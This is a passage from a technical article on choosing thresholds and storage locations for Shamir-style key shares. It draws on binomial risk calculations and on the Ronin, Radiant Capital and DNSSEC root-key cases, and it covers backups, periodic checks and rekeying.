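Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, also look for the threshold with the lowest expected loss, but they work with the ratio of the threshold to the number of keys, τ = t/n, instead of starting from individual shares. They assume that the chance of access falls smoothly as τ rises, as 1 − aτ²/2 for the user and 1 − bτ²/2 for the attacker. If the user is locked out, the user loses everything. If both have access, a coin flip decides who gets the coins, so the user loses half the value on average. The best ratio is then the square root of (b−a)/(ab).

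They treat 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because both have τ = 2/3, though they acknowledge that such schemes may differ in practice. With independent shares, theft in the table above is about 500 times less likely under 4-of-6 than under 2-of-3, and loss is about three times less likely.

Their most surprising conclusion, that better protection against theft should lead the user to choose a higher threshold, contradicts the binomial formulas. They argue that locking keys in a safe makes a high threshold "cheaper". But if the owner of five shares halves the compromise rate c from 2% to 1%, and theft and loss are equally bad, the best rule changes from 3-of-5 to 2-of-5. Sah proves more generally that when theft is at least as bad as loss, a lower compromise rate never calls for a higher threshold.

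The two models disagree because they represent better security differently. Ray and Saraswathi represent it as a larger b, which makes the attacker's chances fall more steeply as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold prevents more theft. In the binomial model, a safe lowers c for each share. This makes an adversary less likely to hold exactly t shares, so raising the threshold prevents less theft. The binomial answer is the better choice for independent shares because its curves follow from counting shares, whereas Ray and Saraswathi chose their curves to obtain an exact solution and leave their full shape to future research.

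In both models, if shares are less likely to go missing, for instance because their holders engrave them on fire-resistant metal, the owner can usually set a higher threshold without too much risk of permanent loss.

### Three trustees

The formulas also apply to the choice between 3-of-3 and 2-of-3 that the IACR faced after its failed election. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key during an election, the chance of losing the result under 3-of-3 is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. Under 2-of-3, the result is lost only if at least two trustees lose their keys. The chance of that is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%, about one-fiftieth of the chance under 3-of-3.

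If each trustee were also 2% likely to collude or leak a key, 3-of-3 would be the better choice only if exposing the votes were more than 49 times worse than repeating the election. If each trustee were 0.5% likely to do so, exposure would have to be more than about 770 times worse.

The chance of at least one failed count also grows with the number of elections. If the trustees create new keys for each election, it reaches 45% after ten elections under 3-of-3 and 1.2% under 2-of-3.

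### The period matters

A 5% chance of losing a share means little unless the owner specifies a time period. Brandão and colleagues distinguish reliability, the chance of never failing a security goal, from availability, the proportion of time the goal is met, and point out that both depend on an application's "mission time". Eyal summarizes a key's whole history as a single set of chances at the moment the owner wants to use it.

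If the per-period rates u and c stay constant and nobody replaces missing or leaked shares, the rates over m periods are 1 − (1−u)^m and 1 − (1−c)^m. Suppose the five-year rates are 5% and 2%.

| Years without replacing shares | u | c | Theft, 3-of-5 | Loss, 3-of-5 | Loss, 4-of-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0.0078% | 0.12% | 0.019% |
| 10 | 9.8% | 4.0% | 0.058% | 0.80% | 0.25% |
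| 20 | 18.5% | 7.8% | 0.42% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

Doubling the period from five to ten years roughly doubles the chance that each share fails, but the risks to the key rise about sevenfold, because three shares have to fail for it to be stolen or lost. A scheme that looks very safe over five years can therefore be unsuitable for keeping a file for twenty. Adding shareholders also helps less over longer periods. Key loss is six times less likely under 4-of-7 than under 3-of-5 over five years, but only about 1.8 times less likely over twenty.

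The periods for u and c can differ. The owner must be able to use the shares until the last day anyone might need the file, while an adversary who has copied the encrypted file can keep collecting shares for as long as its contents are worth stealing. Suppose the owner needs the file for five years, it stays sensitive for twenty, and the shareholders keep their shares throughout. Then u is 5% and c is 7.8%, and 3-of-5 is the best rule only up to a cost ratio of about 5, instead of 280. Shareholders can shorten the period for c by destroying their shares once the owner no longer needs the file.

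Temporary absences also count if the owner has a deadline. A shareholder who is unreachable for a month still has the share, but an owner who needs the key this week cannot use it. The same five shares can therefore have a low u for an archive and a much higher u for an emergency.

Ray and Saraswathi instead model time by multiplying the user's overall chance of access by a factor that shrinks at the same rate whatever the threshold. But if individual shares fail independently, the chance that a key survives depends heavily on the threshold. With the rates in the table, a 5-of-5 key has a 36% chance of surviving twenty years, and a 1-of-5 key has a 99.98% chance.

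### How little anyone knows about the rates

Eyal concluded in 2021 that user studies of how often keys fail are "critically missing". He took the frequency of wallet failures as a sign that people underestimate the risk to their own keys. Mouallem and Eyal studied how to combine passwords, devices and other credentials in *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023), and still knew of no public studies or statistics. They tried various combinations of assumed rates and got qualitatively similar results.

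An organisation's own record is rarely long enough to give a reliable estimate of the loss rate. Suppose five shareholders have kept their shares for six years and lost none, which makes 30 share-years. Even if the true loss rate were 9.5% a year, there would be a one in twenty chance of seeing no losses. To rule out a rate above 1% a year with 95% confidence, the organisation would need about 300 share-years without a loss, or sixty years with five shareholders.

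The compromise rate c is even harder to estimate. An owner can discover that a share is missing by asking its holder for it, but a copied share may leave no trace, so counting known leaks gives at most a lower limit for c.

Small errors in the assumed rates cause large errors in the calculated risks. The one lost IACR key was consistent with a loss rate from well under 1% to about 10% per key. Under 3-of-5, a 1% rate gives a key-loss risk of 0.001%, while a 10% rate gives 0.86%, almost 900 times as much. Owners should therefore present such figures as estimates, not measurements.

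The choice of threshold is less sensitive to these rates. If c is 2% and theft is ten times worse than loss, 3-of-5 is the best rule for five shares at any u from 1% to 10%. With the same weighting and u at 5%, it is best for any c from about 0.34% to 6.2%. An owner who is unsure of the rates can run the calculation at both ends of a plausible range and see whether the best threshold changes.

Mouallem and Eyal point out that anyone who designs such a scheme estimates these chances, even if only implicitly. With the decision rule, we can work backwards from the chosen threshold to that estimate. For example, someone who chooses 3-of-5, believes that theft is a thousand times worse than loss, and expects 5% of shares to become unavailable is in effect assuming that an adversary's chance of obtaining any one share is below 1.3%.

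## What if several shares fail together, and where should they be kept?

The binomial formulas assume that shares are lost or stolen independently. But a fire can burn every share in a building, and a fault in one manufacturer's devices can destroy or expose every share stored on them. An employer can order its staff to hand over their shares, and a court can order everyone in its jurisdiction to do so. A gang that finds two people with shares together can threaten both. A set of shares that a single event can affect is called a fault domain.

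### A floor under the risk of loss

Reliability engineers call such an event a common-cause failure. Their simplest model, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction beta (β) of each component's failures affect every component at once and that the rest affect only that component.

Suppose each share has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable and β is 2%. The chance of an event that disables every share, and so loses the key, is then 2% of 5%, or 0.1%. Without such an event, the risk of key loss under 4-of-7 is still the 0.019% calculated for independent shares. The total risk is therefore 0.1% + 99.9% × 0.019%, or about 0.12%.

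| Rule | Risk of key loss, independent shares | Risk with a 0.1% common event |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.22% |
| 4-of-7 | 0.019% | 0.12% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.0033% | 0.10% |
| 8-of-15 | 0.00002% | 0.10% |

Increasing the number of shareholders from seven to fifteen makes key loss from independent failures about a thousand times less likely, but the common event keeps the total risk at 0.1% or higher. Halving the chance of that event would help more, cutting the risk under 4-of-7 to about 0.07%.

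A shared flaw also sets a minimum theft risk, whatever the threshold. If there is a 0.01% chance that a flaw in one maker's devices exposes every share, the theft risk under 4-of-7 rises roughly twentyfold, from 0.0005% to about 0.01%.

An event that affects every share does the same damage at any threshold, so it is no reason to prefer one threshold over another. Most real events affect only some of the shares, and the outcome then depends on the threshold t and where the shares are kept.

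### How many shares may one place hold?

A key survives the theft of up to t−1 shares and the loss of up to n−t. To withstand a burglary or a disaster in any one fault domain, the owner must therefore keep no more shares there than the smaller of these two numbers.

Two sites can never meet this condition. Suppose the owner uses sites A and B. If the material at A is enough to restore the key, a burglar at A can steal it, and if it isn't enough, a fire at B makes the key unrecoverable. This is true for any t and n, even if the owner keeps copies of some shares at both sites. Counting shares gives the same result: site A may hold at most t−1 shares and site B at most n−t, for a total of n−1, so one share can't be stored at either site.

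| Rule | Most shares in one domain | Fewest domains | Example of a spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 3 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 4-of-7 | 3 | 3 | 3, 3, 1 |
| 5-of-7 | 2 | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| 4-of-5 | 1 | 5 | 1 in each |
| 8-of-9 | 1 | 9 | 1 in each |
| 3-of-11 | 2 | 6 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |

Shamir's majority rule, n = 2t−1, always fits into three domains if t is at least two. Thresholds far from a majority need more domains. Under 5-of-7, three domains can hold only six of the seven shares without exceeding the limit for each domain, so the owner needs a fourth. No distribution works for 1-of-n or n-of-n, because the limit for each domain is then zero.

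An example shows how much spreading shares across buildings matters. Assume a 3-of-5 rule with the usual 5% and 2% rates for each share. Each building also has a 1% chance of a disaster that makes every share in it unusable, and a separate 1% chance of a burglar copying them all.

| Where the five shares are | Risk of key theft | Risk of key loss |
|---|---|---|
| One building | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Two buildings (3, 2) | 1.1% | 1.3% |
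| Three buildings (2, 2, 1) | 0.15% | 0.44% |
| Five buildings (1 each) | 0.025% | 0.19% |

Keeping the shares in two buildings is slightly worse than keeping them all in one. Destroying the building with three shares still loses the key, and destroying the other leaves exactly three shares, all of which must then work. Three buildings cut both risks sharply, but a disaster at a site with two shares still leaves no spares and a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one of the remaining three is missing. Five buildings are better still because a disaster at one destroys only one share.

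The placement rule protects against trouble in only one domain at a time. Under the 2, 2, 1 spread, any two sites together hold at least three shares. To survive trouble at any two sites, an owner needs at least five sites. Four are too few because they can be grouped into two pairs, and the proof about two sites then applies to the pairs.

### Vendors, employers and governments

The same limit applies to every kind of fault domain. *Mission Impossible*, the paper on master keys, proposes putting each share in its own network segment behind a firewall. This makes it harder for an intruder to move from one share to the next, but one administrator may still run all the segments. Keeping five shares in five cities does not protect them from a device maker's mistake if all five are on that maker's devices.

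For a 3-of-5 rule, no maker, employer or country should account for more than two shares. The arrangement below satisfies this.

| Shareholder | Site | Device maker | Employer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X | The owner | 1 |
| 2 | A | Y | The owner | 1 |
| 3 | B | X | A law firm | 2 |
| 4 | C | Y | A bank | 2 |
| 5 | D | Z | A university | 3 |

These demands conflict. If the owner's staff may hold only two shares, the owner can't open its own archive without an outsider. The outsiders also have to come from at least two independent organisations, because the owner and a single outside firm would make only two domains, which is never enough. An owner that wants to act alone must let its staff hold three shares, but then an executive who can give orders to all three can take the key.

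Using three device makers limits the damage any one of them can do, but the third may make a worse product than the other two, and the owner's staff must learn to maintain all three. People who hold key shares abroad are beyond the reach of a domestic court, but they are also harder for the owner to supervise. If an American company runs a data centre in Frankfurt, both German and American courts may be able to reach a share stored there.

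The risk of violent threats depends on who can find the shareholders. Keeping their names secret helps, but outsiders then can't judge whether the shareholders are independent. Shareholders who meet in one room to restore the key are a single fault domain during the meeting, however far apart they live.

### Ronin: five keys within one company's reach

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Its bridge held coins that players had moved from Ethereum to Ronin. Nine computers, called validators, each had their own key, and any five could approve a withdrawal. This was a multi-signature arrangement, but keys count toward the threshold just as shares do.

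According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. That is the most the placement rule allows under 5-of-9. Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's community, ran another. In November 2021, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to help it handle heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so a thief who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could still obtain the five signatures needed without compromising another organisation.

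On 23 March 2022 thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a coin tied to the dollar. Protos' *Radiant Capital’s $50M crypto hack underlines DeFi’s multisig dependence* puts the total at over $600 million. Sky Mavis noticed six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

Ronin explained that it had chosen a threshold of five because some validators lagged behind the rest of the network. It had considered how often validators were unavailable but not how many of them one intruder could reach. After the theft it raised the requirement to eight of nine, as Fortune (2022) also reported. Two missing keys would then stop all withdrawals, so no domain may hold more than one key, and any company with two validators could stop withdrawals by going offline. The higher threshold was tolerable as an emergency measure because a bridge can pause and resume.

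When Ronin published *Back to Building*, its review of the theft, the network had eleven validators and planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. When the bridge reopened in June 2022, Ronin required signatures from 70% of validators for ordinary withdrawals and 90% for those of $1 million or more. With eleven validators, that would mean eight and ten signatures. Withdrawals of $10 million or more also needed a human check and a seven-day review.

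Adding validators makes theft harder only if other organisations run them. Ronin blamed its theft on having too few validators, but if Sky Mavis had run 12 of 21, it could have met a simple majority alone. If nine independent organisations had held Ronin's nine keys, with no standing permissions between them, a breach of Sky Mavis would have yielded one signature.

### Radiant Capital: three of eleven

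In October 2024, thieves obtained approvals from three developers at Radiant Capital, a platform for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency, and took more than $50 million. Three approvals were enough because Radiant had a 3-of-11 rule, according to the security firm Halborn, which estimates the loss at $53 million. The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen* lists about $33.5 million in ether and $19.3 million in another coin, which add up to almost the same figure. Others said the loss could be as high as $58 million.

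Radiant said its developers lived in different places and used hardware wallets, which made a coordinated physical attack less likely, but the thieves attacked remotely. The three developers worked on the same project and approved transactions through the same program, so they shared at least two fault domains. Radiant also thought the thieves had probably targeted more than three devices.

Even with independent signers, 3-of-11 is much weaker against theft than 3-of-5. A thief can choose three signers out of eleven in 165 ways, compared with ten ways out of five. At a compromise rate of 2% per signer, the theft risk is 0.12%, about fifteen times as high as under 3-of-5. Halborn also notes that eleven signers gave the attacker more possible targets.

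With the rates used above (u = 5%, c = 2%), 3-of-11 would be best only if losing access were some 200,000 times worse than theft. A low threshold makes more sense if signers are often busy. If each signer had a 40% chance of being away when an approval was due, 3-of-11 would be best as long as theft was no more than about twenty times worse than a missed approval. The Daily Hodl's *DeFi Platform Radiant Capital Shutting Down Following $50,000,000 Hack* (2026) notes that the theft happened during a routine adjustment. Radiant had apparently picked a threshold that suited routine work, and the same three approvals could hand over control of its customers' money.

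Radiant suspended operations after the theft, and on 1 June 2026 it announced that it was closing permanently. If it had kept eleven signers, Sah's formula would have given 6-of-11 for any cost ratio between about 4 and 4,000, at the same 5% and 2% rates. With that threshold, each fault domain may hold up to five keys, so a project whose developers hold all eleven would still break the placement rule.

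Other projects had similar thresholds at the time. Protos cites a researcher's list in which two signatures were enough to move $676 million on one network, and three were enough on each of four others, which held $1.756 billion in total. The list doesn't show who held the keys, so the thresholds are only an upper limit on how many separate breaches a thief would have needed.

### One adversary behind every attempt

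American authorities attributed the Ronin theft to Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea. The security firm Mandiant attributed the Radiant theft to another North Korean group, according to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*. A capable adversary is itself a common cause of failure, because once it targets an owner, every shareholder is in more danger at once.

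Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a group targets the owner of a 3-of-5 key, and that it has a 40% chance of obtaining each share if it does. Otherwise, the chance per share is about 1.6%. Each share's average chance of compromise is still 2%, so an owner who counted past leaks would find nothing unusual. But the theft risk is 0.32%, about forty times as high as with independent shares.

This also changes the best threshold. In this example, moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 becomes worthwhile at a cost ratio of about 9 instead of 280. The 1% and 40% are invented, but in general the best threshold tends to rise if the chances of theft are correlated in this way and the chances of loss are not. A correlated risk of loss, such as all five shareholders retiring in the same year, tends to lower it.

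### The recovery shares of the internet's root key

DNSSEC, the system that signs the internet's address records, has a root key whose shareholders are unusually well documented. IANA, which runs the internet's central registries, manages the key on behalf of the non-profit ICANN. Two facilities on opposite sides of the United States each keep the working key in two hardware modules. Each facility has seven officers, any three of whom can activate its modules. Both facilities also hold encrypted backups of the key, and seven other people hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups.

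IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the threshold for these recovery shares at 5-of-7. Kim Davies, who heads IANA, said in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) that four were enough. The policy's change log, which goes back to 2018, records no change of threshold, so he probably misspoke. A 4-of-7 threshold would survive the loss of one more share than 5-of-7.

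| Country of residence | Recovery shares |
|---|---|
| United States | 2 |
| New Zealand | 1 |
| Czechia | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 |
| China | 1 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 1 |

The countries come from IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, its public list of key-holders. No country holds more than two shares, the most that a 5-of-7 scheme can lose and still recover the key. The European Union also holds two if counted as one jurisdiction. Key-holders can't come from ICANN, from its subsidiary that operates the key, or from Verisign, the company that maintains the signed records. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* also calls for the widest geographic and cultural diversity.

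The encrypted backups are much less spread out than the shares, because they are kept in the same safes as the modules they are meant to replace. The 2025 policy still requires this. Davies pointed out in 2021 that few disasters would destroy all four modules but spare the backups, a problem he called "fate sharing". He suggested storing the backups elsewhere or building a third facility, but warned that another site would give attackers another target. Spreading the shareholders over six countries makes the backup key hard to steal, but does little to protect the root key against a disaster in the United States.

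ICANN's workshop also discussed whether 5-of-7 or any other pair of numbers was right. Steve Crocker, a former chair of ICANN's board, thought the numbers should come from estimates of collusion and absence. He mentioned targets of one in a million or one in a billion for collusion, and one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for absence. He had tried the calculation for a simple k-of-n rule some years earlier and found that the groups would have to be "enormously bigger".

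His result depends heavily on the absence rate. With u = 5% and c = 2%, a 5-of-8 rule would meet the looser targets of one in a million for theft and one in 1,000 for loss. If each shareholder had a 20% chance of being absent, the smallest group that met both targets would have 14 people and a threshold of six. Both results assume that shares fail independently. If a single event had a one in 100,000 chance of exposing enough shares to reach the threshold, the theft target would be out of reach.

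### What distance costs

Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher whose discoveries helped make the case for signing the root, held one of the seven recovery shares until he died in April 2021. He had kept its location secret, as his role required, and neither IANA nor his family knew where it was. IANA had no emergency contact for him and found his relatives only because they were speaking to the press. After months of probate, the family traced the share to a safe deposit box in New York, across the country from his home in San Francisco, and flew there to have the box drilled open. IANA had the share by late October, still in its sealed bag from 2010.

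A shareholder in the next office would have been easier to replace. Davies proposed collecting emergency contacts, or treating a dead shareholder's share as lost. Crocker suggested that shareholders record where their shares are kept in a file that several people must cooperate to decrypt. That file would have saved months, but thieves would have a reason to steal it.

Issuing a new set of shares would normally have been quicker, but it required all seven shareholders, or six and a successor, to travel to the United States, and the pandemic had closed many borders. Kaminsky's share was the only one in the country, and the other six shareholders lived in Burkina Faso, Czechia, Denmark, China, Trinidad and Tobago, and Canada. Because IANA had spread the shares across countries, all the remaining shareholders had to cross the US border once his share was out of reach.

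The US border is still a fault domain. Five of the seven current shareholders live outside the United States, and the placement rule allows only two of them to depend on entering the country. The American government can't collect five shares at home, but it could block a recovery by refusing entry. Its customs officers could also seize a share from a traveller's luggage, and the owner would then have to assume they had copied it. IANA's policy does apply the placement rule to transport in one case, when couriers carry temporary shares between facilities. No single courier may have enough to rebuild the key.

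Shareholders who live far away may also be unable to arrive in time for an emergency. IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* says that shareholders should expect emergency meetings 48 to 72 hours after they are announced, and must keep a valid passport and, if necessary, an American visa. If each shareholder had an independent 20% chance of missing the meeting, a 5-of-7 recovery would fail at the first attempt about 15% of the time, while the 3-of-7 rule for routine work would fail about 0.5% of the time.

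Delays can also add up when a single problem affects every key-holder or device. A timeline from NOG.fi, a group of network operators, shows that IANA planned to change the root key in 2021, but the key-holders couldn't travel in 2020 or 2021. IANA generated a new key in 2023, then abandoned it because the hardware modules, all the same model, were nearing the end of their supported life. The replacement is due to enter service on 11 October 2026, five years later than planned.

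Remote shareholders are also harder to check. Every year, IANA asks each one for evidence that the card and its sealed bag are safe, which confirms possession but not that the card still works. It repeats background checks every five years, but it can't observe how a volunteer on another continent looks after a share daily. An employer could observe this among its own staff, but those shareholders would all be in the same fault domain.

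IANA can accept these weaknesses because it can replace the root key. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers what to do if the recovery shareholders are unavailable. Staff would generate a temporary key, sign the records with it and publish it for the rest of the internet to trust. A new key can't decrypt an old archive, so the archive's owner has to be sure that t shareholders can eventually meet or send their shares, even if it takes months.

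## Do backup copies and regular checks help?

An owner can also protect an archive without recruiting more shareholders. Each shareholder can keep a second copy of their share, and the owner can regularly check that the shares still work and replace any that don't. Both measures lower the unavailability rate u. But a second copy gives thieves another target, and a check exposes a share by taking it out of its safe.

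Takei and Shudo's *Pragmatic Analysis of Key Management for Cryptocurrency Custodians* traces this conflict to 1979. That year Blakley, who devised a key-splitting method at the same time as Shamir, worked out how many copies of a key an organisation should keep.

### A second copy of each share

Suppose five shareholders each keep two copies of their share, in two places that no single event can reach. The owner loses the use of a share only if both copies fail, so u falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. A thief needs only one copy, so c rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. Finding both copies still gives the thief only one share, because they are the same point on the line. According to Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, the company's hardware modules for storing keys reject a copy of a share that someone has already presented.

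| Rule | Copies of each share | Risk of key theft | Risk of key loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 1 | 0.0078% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 0.058% | 0.00002% |
| 4-of-5 | 1 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 0.0012% | 0.0062% |

If the threshold stays at 3-of-5, backup copies nearly eliminate key loss but make theft more than seven times as likely. They therefore reduce expected harm only if theft is less than about 2.3 times as bad as loss. Adding copies and raising the threshold to 4-of-5 makes loss about nineteen times less likely and theft about six times less likely than 3-of-5 with single copies.

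Copying helps because it divides u by twenty but only doubles c. Under 4-of-5, the key is lost when two shares are unavailable, so the risk of loss falls by a factor of nearly 20², or 400. Theft requires four shares to leak, so the risk of theft rises by a factor of nearly 2⁴, or 16. With single copies, 4-of-5 has far more theft resistance than most owners need and far too much risk of loss, so copying gives up some of that resistance to reduce the risk of loss.

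The decision rule also favors a higher threshold when backups are better. With two independent copies, 4-of-5 is better than 3-of-5 once theft is 0.11 times as bad as loss, rather than 280 times, and it remains the best choice until theft is about 1,050 times as bad. Ray and Saraswathi's model gives the same result.

An owner who can find ten independent places should store ten different shares in them rather than two copies each of five. A 6-of-10 rule has the same 0.006% risk of loss as a 4-of-5 rule with copies, and it makes theft about 950 times less likely. Copies make sense for owners who can find only five people they trust.

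### Copies kept together

If a shareholder keeps both copies in the same drawer, every accident destroys both and u stays at 5%. If the owner has also raised the threshold to four, the risk of losing the key is the 2.3% shown in the table. The gain can disappear even when the copies are farther apart. If a single event has more than about a 0.9% chance of destroying both copies of a share, 4-of-5 with copies loses the key more often than 3-of-5 without them.

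If a shareholder dies and nobody else knows where the copies are, two copies in two cities are useless. Kaminsky's single share was nearly lost this way. A second copy is more useful if somebody else, such as a notary, can find it.

It is more dangerous to store the second copies of all five shares in one vault, because anyone who breaks into it gets the whole key. If the vault has a 2% chance of a break-in, the theft risk is at least 2%, about 250 times the risk under plain 3-of-5. The limit of t−1 different shares per site applies to copies too.

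Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing secrets, can back up new shares in its own storage when the owner issues them with *operator rekey*. Each share is encrypted to a key that its shareholder holds, so a thief who reads the backup can't decrypt the shares without those keys. The backup is meant for a failed handover, and HashiCorp provides a command to delete it afterwards. It doesn't help a shareholder who has lost their decryption key, and it is lost with the rest of the installation if the storage fails.

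### What a yearly check is worth

Suppose each share has a 1% chance per year of becoming unavailable. If nobody looks for ten years, the chance that a given share has gone is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Under 3-of-5, the key is lost if at least three have gone, which has a chance of

10 × 0.0956³ × 0.9044² + 5 × 0.0956⁴ × 0.9044 + 0.0956⁵ = 0.75%.

If the owner checks every year and immediately replaces missing shares, the key is lost only if three shares fail in the same year. The chance of that is about 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99², or 0.001%, which adds up to 0.01% over ten years. The checks make key loss about 75 times less likely.

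| Time between checks | Key loss in ten years, 3-of-5 | Key loss in ten years, 4-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0.75% | 7.5% |
| Five years | 0.22% | 4.3% |
| Two years | 0.038% | 1.9% |
| One year | 0.0099% | 0.98% |
| Six months | 0.0025% | 0.50% |

Halving the time between checks cuts the risk of losing the key to about a quarter under 3-of-5, but only to a half under 4-of-5, where two failures between checks are enough to lose it. Checks also let an owner use a higher threshold. A 4-of-5 key checked yearly is nearly as safe from loss as a 3-of-5 key that is never checked, and at the earlier compromise rate of 2% per five years, theft is about fifty times less likely.

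These figures assume that a check finds every failure. Suppose half of the failures leave a card that looks intact but no longer works, and the owner checks only that the card is still there. Over ten years, the hidden failures alone would create a 0.11% chance of losing a 3-of-5 key, eleven times the figure for complete checks, unless the owner issued new shares during that time. IANA does this weaker kind of check when it asks each year for evidence of the card and its sealed bag.

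No check of this sort finds a leak, since a share that someone has copied still passes every test.

### Checking a share without exposing the key

A shareholder can prove that they hold a correct share without revealing it. This relies on verifiable secret sharing, in which the person who splits the key also publishes a few numbers for checking each share. *Mission Impossible* credits Paul Feldman with the version for Shamir's scheme.

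In the earlier example, the key is 11, the line is 11 + 5x modulo 17, and shareholder 2 has the share 4. The owner picks a second prime, 103, and the number 8, whose powers modulo 103 repeat after exactly seventeen steps. The owner publishes 8 to the power of the key, 8¹¹ = 23, and 8 to the power of the slope, 8⁵ = 14, both modulo 103. Shareholder 2 calculates 8⁴ = 79, also modulo 103. Anyone can check this against the published numbers, because 23 × 14² is also 79 modulo 103. With a false share of 5, the shareholder would get 14, and the check would fail.

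The number 79 can also serve as a public key, with the share as the matching private key. This allows a check that a shareholder can't pass with an old answer:

1. The owner picks a fresh random number and sends it to the shareholder.
2. The shareholder takes out the share, inspects the seal, and loads the share into a device that never connects to a network.
3. The device signs the random number with the share, and the shareholder returns only the signature.
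4. The owner tests the signature against the share's public number.
5. The shareholder repeats the procedure with the second copy, then seals both and puts them back.

Testing both copies matters because an unchecked second copy is the kind of backup that failed Prime Trust.

Feldman's method gives up part of Shamir's guarantee, because anyone who can work out which power of 8 gives 23 has the key. That takes at most seventeen attempts with numbers this small. With numbers of realistic size, no ordinary computer can do it in a useful time, but a large quantum computer could. An owner who must protect a file for decades should therefore keep the "published" numbers private and use them only for checks.

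### Rehearsing a recovery

Five correct shares don't guarantee that anyone can still open the archive. *Recommendation for Key Management*, a draft of NIST guidance (Barker and Barker, 2025), lists events to plan for, including losing access to the software or hardware that reads the keys and losing the records that connect keys with their owners.

A full rehearsal on a test key finds such problems. The owner splits the test key under the same rule as the real one and gives the shares to the same people on the same kind of cards. The owner also encrypts a small file in two layers, like the archive, and stores it beside the archive. On the day, the owner chooses t shareholders by lot, since the same volunteers would otherwise do it every time. They travel or send their shares as they would in an emergency, restore the test key on the recovery machine and open the file. The owner compares the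 file with the original and notes how long everything took. Under 3-of-5, two rehearsals can involve all five shareholders.

The recovery machine should have no connection to the live system. HashiCorp's *Restore a Vault snapshot* explains that a restored test copy may otherwise start revoking passwords and other credentials that the live system still uses.

A test key cannot show whether the real shares still restore the real key. The signature check shows this for shares issued by Feldman's method. Other owners can have a hardware module compute what *Mission Impossible* calls a key check value. The module encrypts a string of zeros under the key and releases only a shortened form of the result, which the owner compares with the value recorded when the key was new. The shareholders have to bring the real shares together inside the module, so this check is worth doing less often. For cryptocurrency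 custodians, Takei and Shudo suggest the simpler test of withdrawing a small amount from a new address to make sure that the key controls it.

### The records

For each share, the owner needs to know which issue of shares it belongs to, who has it, how many copies exist, where they are, when someone last checked them and what they found. Barker and Barker recommend logging every access to a key and every change to it, from generation to destruction. They say the log helps the owner date a compromise, narrow down who could have caused it and identify which data the key protected. It also deters misuse by people who know their access is recorded.

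They recommend that owners keep some of these records even after destroying a key. If a copy of the key later turns up where it shouldn't, owners can use the records to identify the files at risk.

Such a list attracts thieves, like the file of share locations that Crocker proposed. The owner can keep names and locations in different places instead of encrypting the list, though this means a slower start in an emergency.

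### What each check exposes

A device that reads a share may copy it, and a shareholder may lose a card on the way to a meeting. If each yearly check adds a 0.01% chance that an adversary obtains a given share, then over ten years c rises from 3.96% to 4.06%, and the theft risk under 3-of-5 rises from 0.058% to 0.063%. The same checks cut the risk of loss by 0.74 percentage points, so they are worthwhile unless theft is more than about 170 times worse than loss. If each check adds a 0.1% chance instead, they are worthwhile unless theft is more than about 14 times worse.

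An owner who considers theft hundreds of times worse than loss therefore needs checks that are very unlikely to expose shares, or fewer checks. Checking remotely by signature helps because the shares stay apart and a compromised device exposes only one of them.

Rehearsing with the real shares adds a risk of theft. If the key had a 0.01% chance of leaking each time shareholders assembled it, ten yearly rehearsals would add about 0.1 percentage points to the theft risk, more than all the other causes in this example combined. This is the main argument for rehearsing on a test key.

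Replacing a missing share also means assembling the key, at least in the simplest procedure, but this is rarely needed. With five shares and a 1% yearly loss rate for each, the owner would find at least one missing about once in twenty years. Shareholders will usually leave more often than that. If they stay for five years on average, about one of the five leaves every year.

### When a shareholder leaves

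When a shareholder leaves, the owner should issue a new set of shares. Handing the old share to a successor is convenient, but nobody can tell whether the departing shareholder kept a copy. If three shares change hands this way under 3-of-5, the three former shareholders may be able to restore the key without any current one.

There are two ways to do this. The owner can keep the key and draw a new line through it. In the example with the key 11, the owner adds 3x to the old line, and the three shares change from 16, 4 and 9 to 2, 10 and 1. Any two new shares still give 11. An old share combined with another shareholder's new one gives the wrong key. For example, 16 from shareholder 1 and 10 from shareholder 2 give 5. But two old shares still give 11, so anyone who has them can open everything the key protects, including files the owner adds later.

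Alternatively, the owner can generate a new key, as Vault does. HashiCorp's *Rekey the server and rotate its encryption key* lists people joining or leaving the organisation among the reasons to do this. The current shareholders must first enter t of the existing shares. Otherwise, according to HashiCorp's *Key Rotation*, a single malicious operator could replace the key and make the existing one worthless. Once they have done so, Vault displays all the new shares on one screen, so the person at that screen could copy them all. The owner can prevent this by having Vault encrypt each new share for its recipient. A verification option lets the shareholders test the new shares before Vault discards the old key, in case nobody wrote them down correctly.

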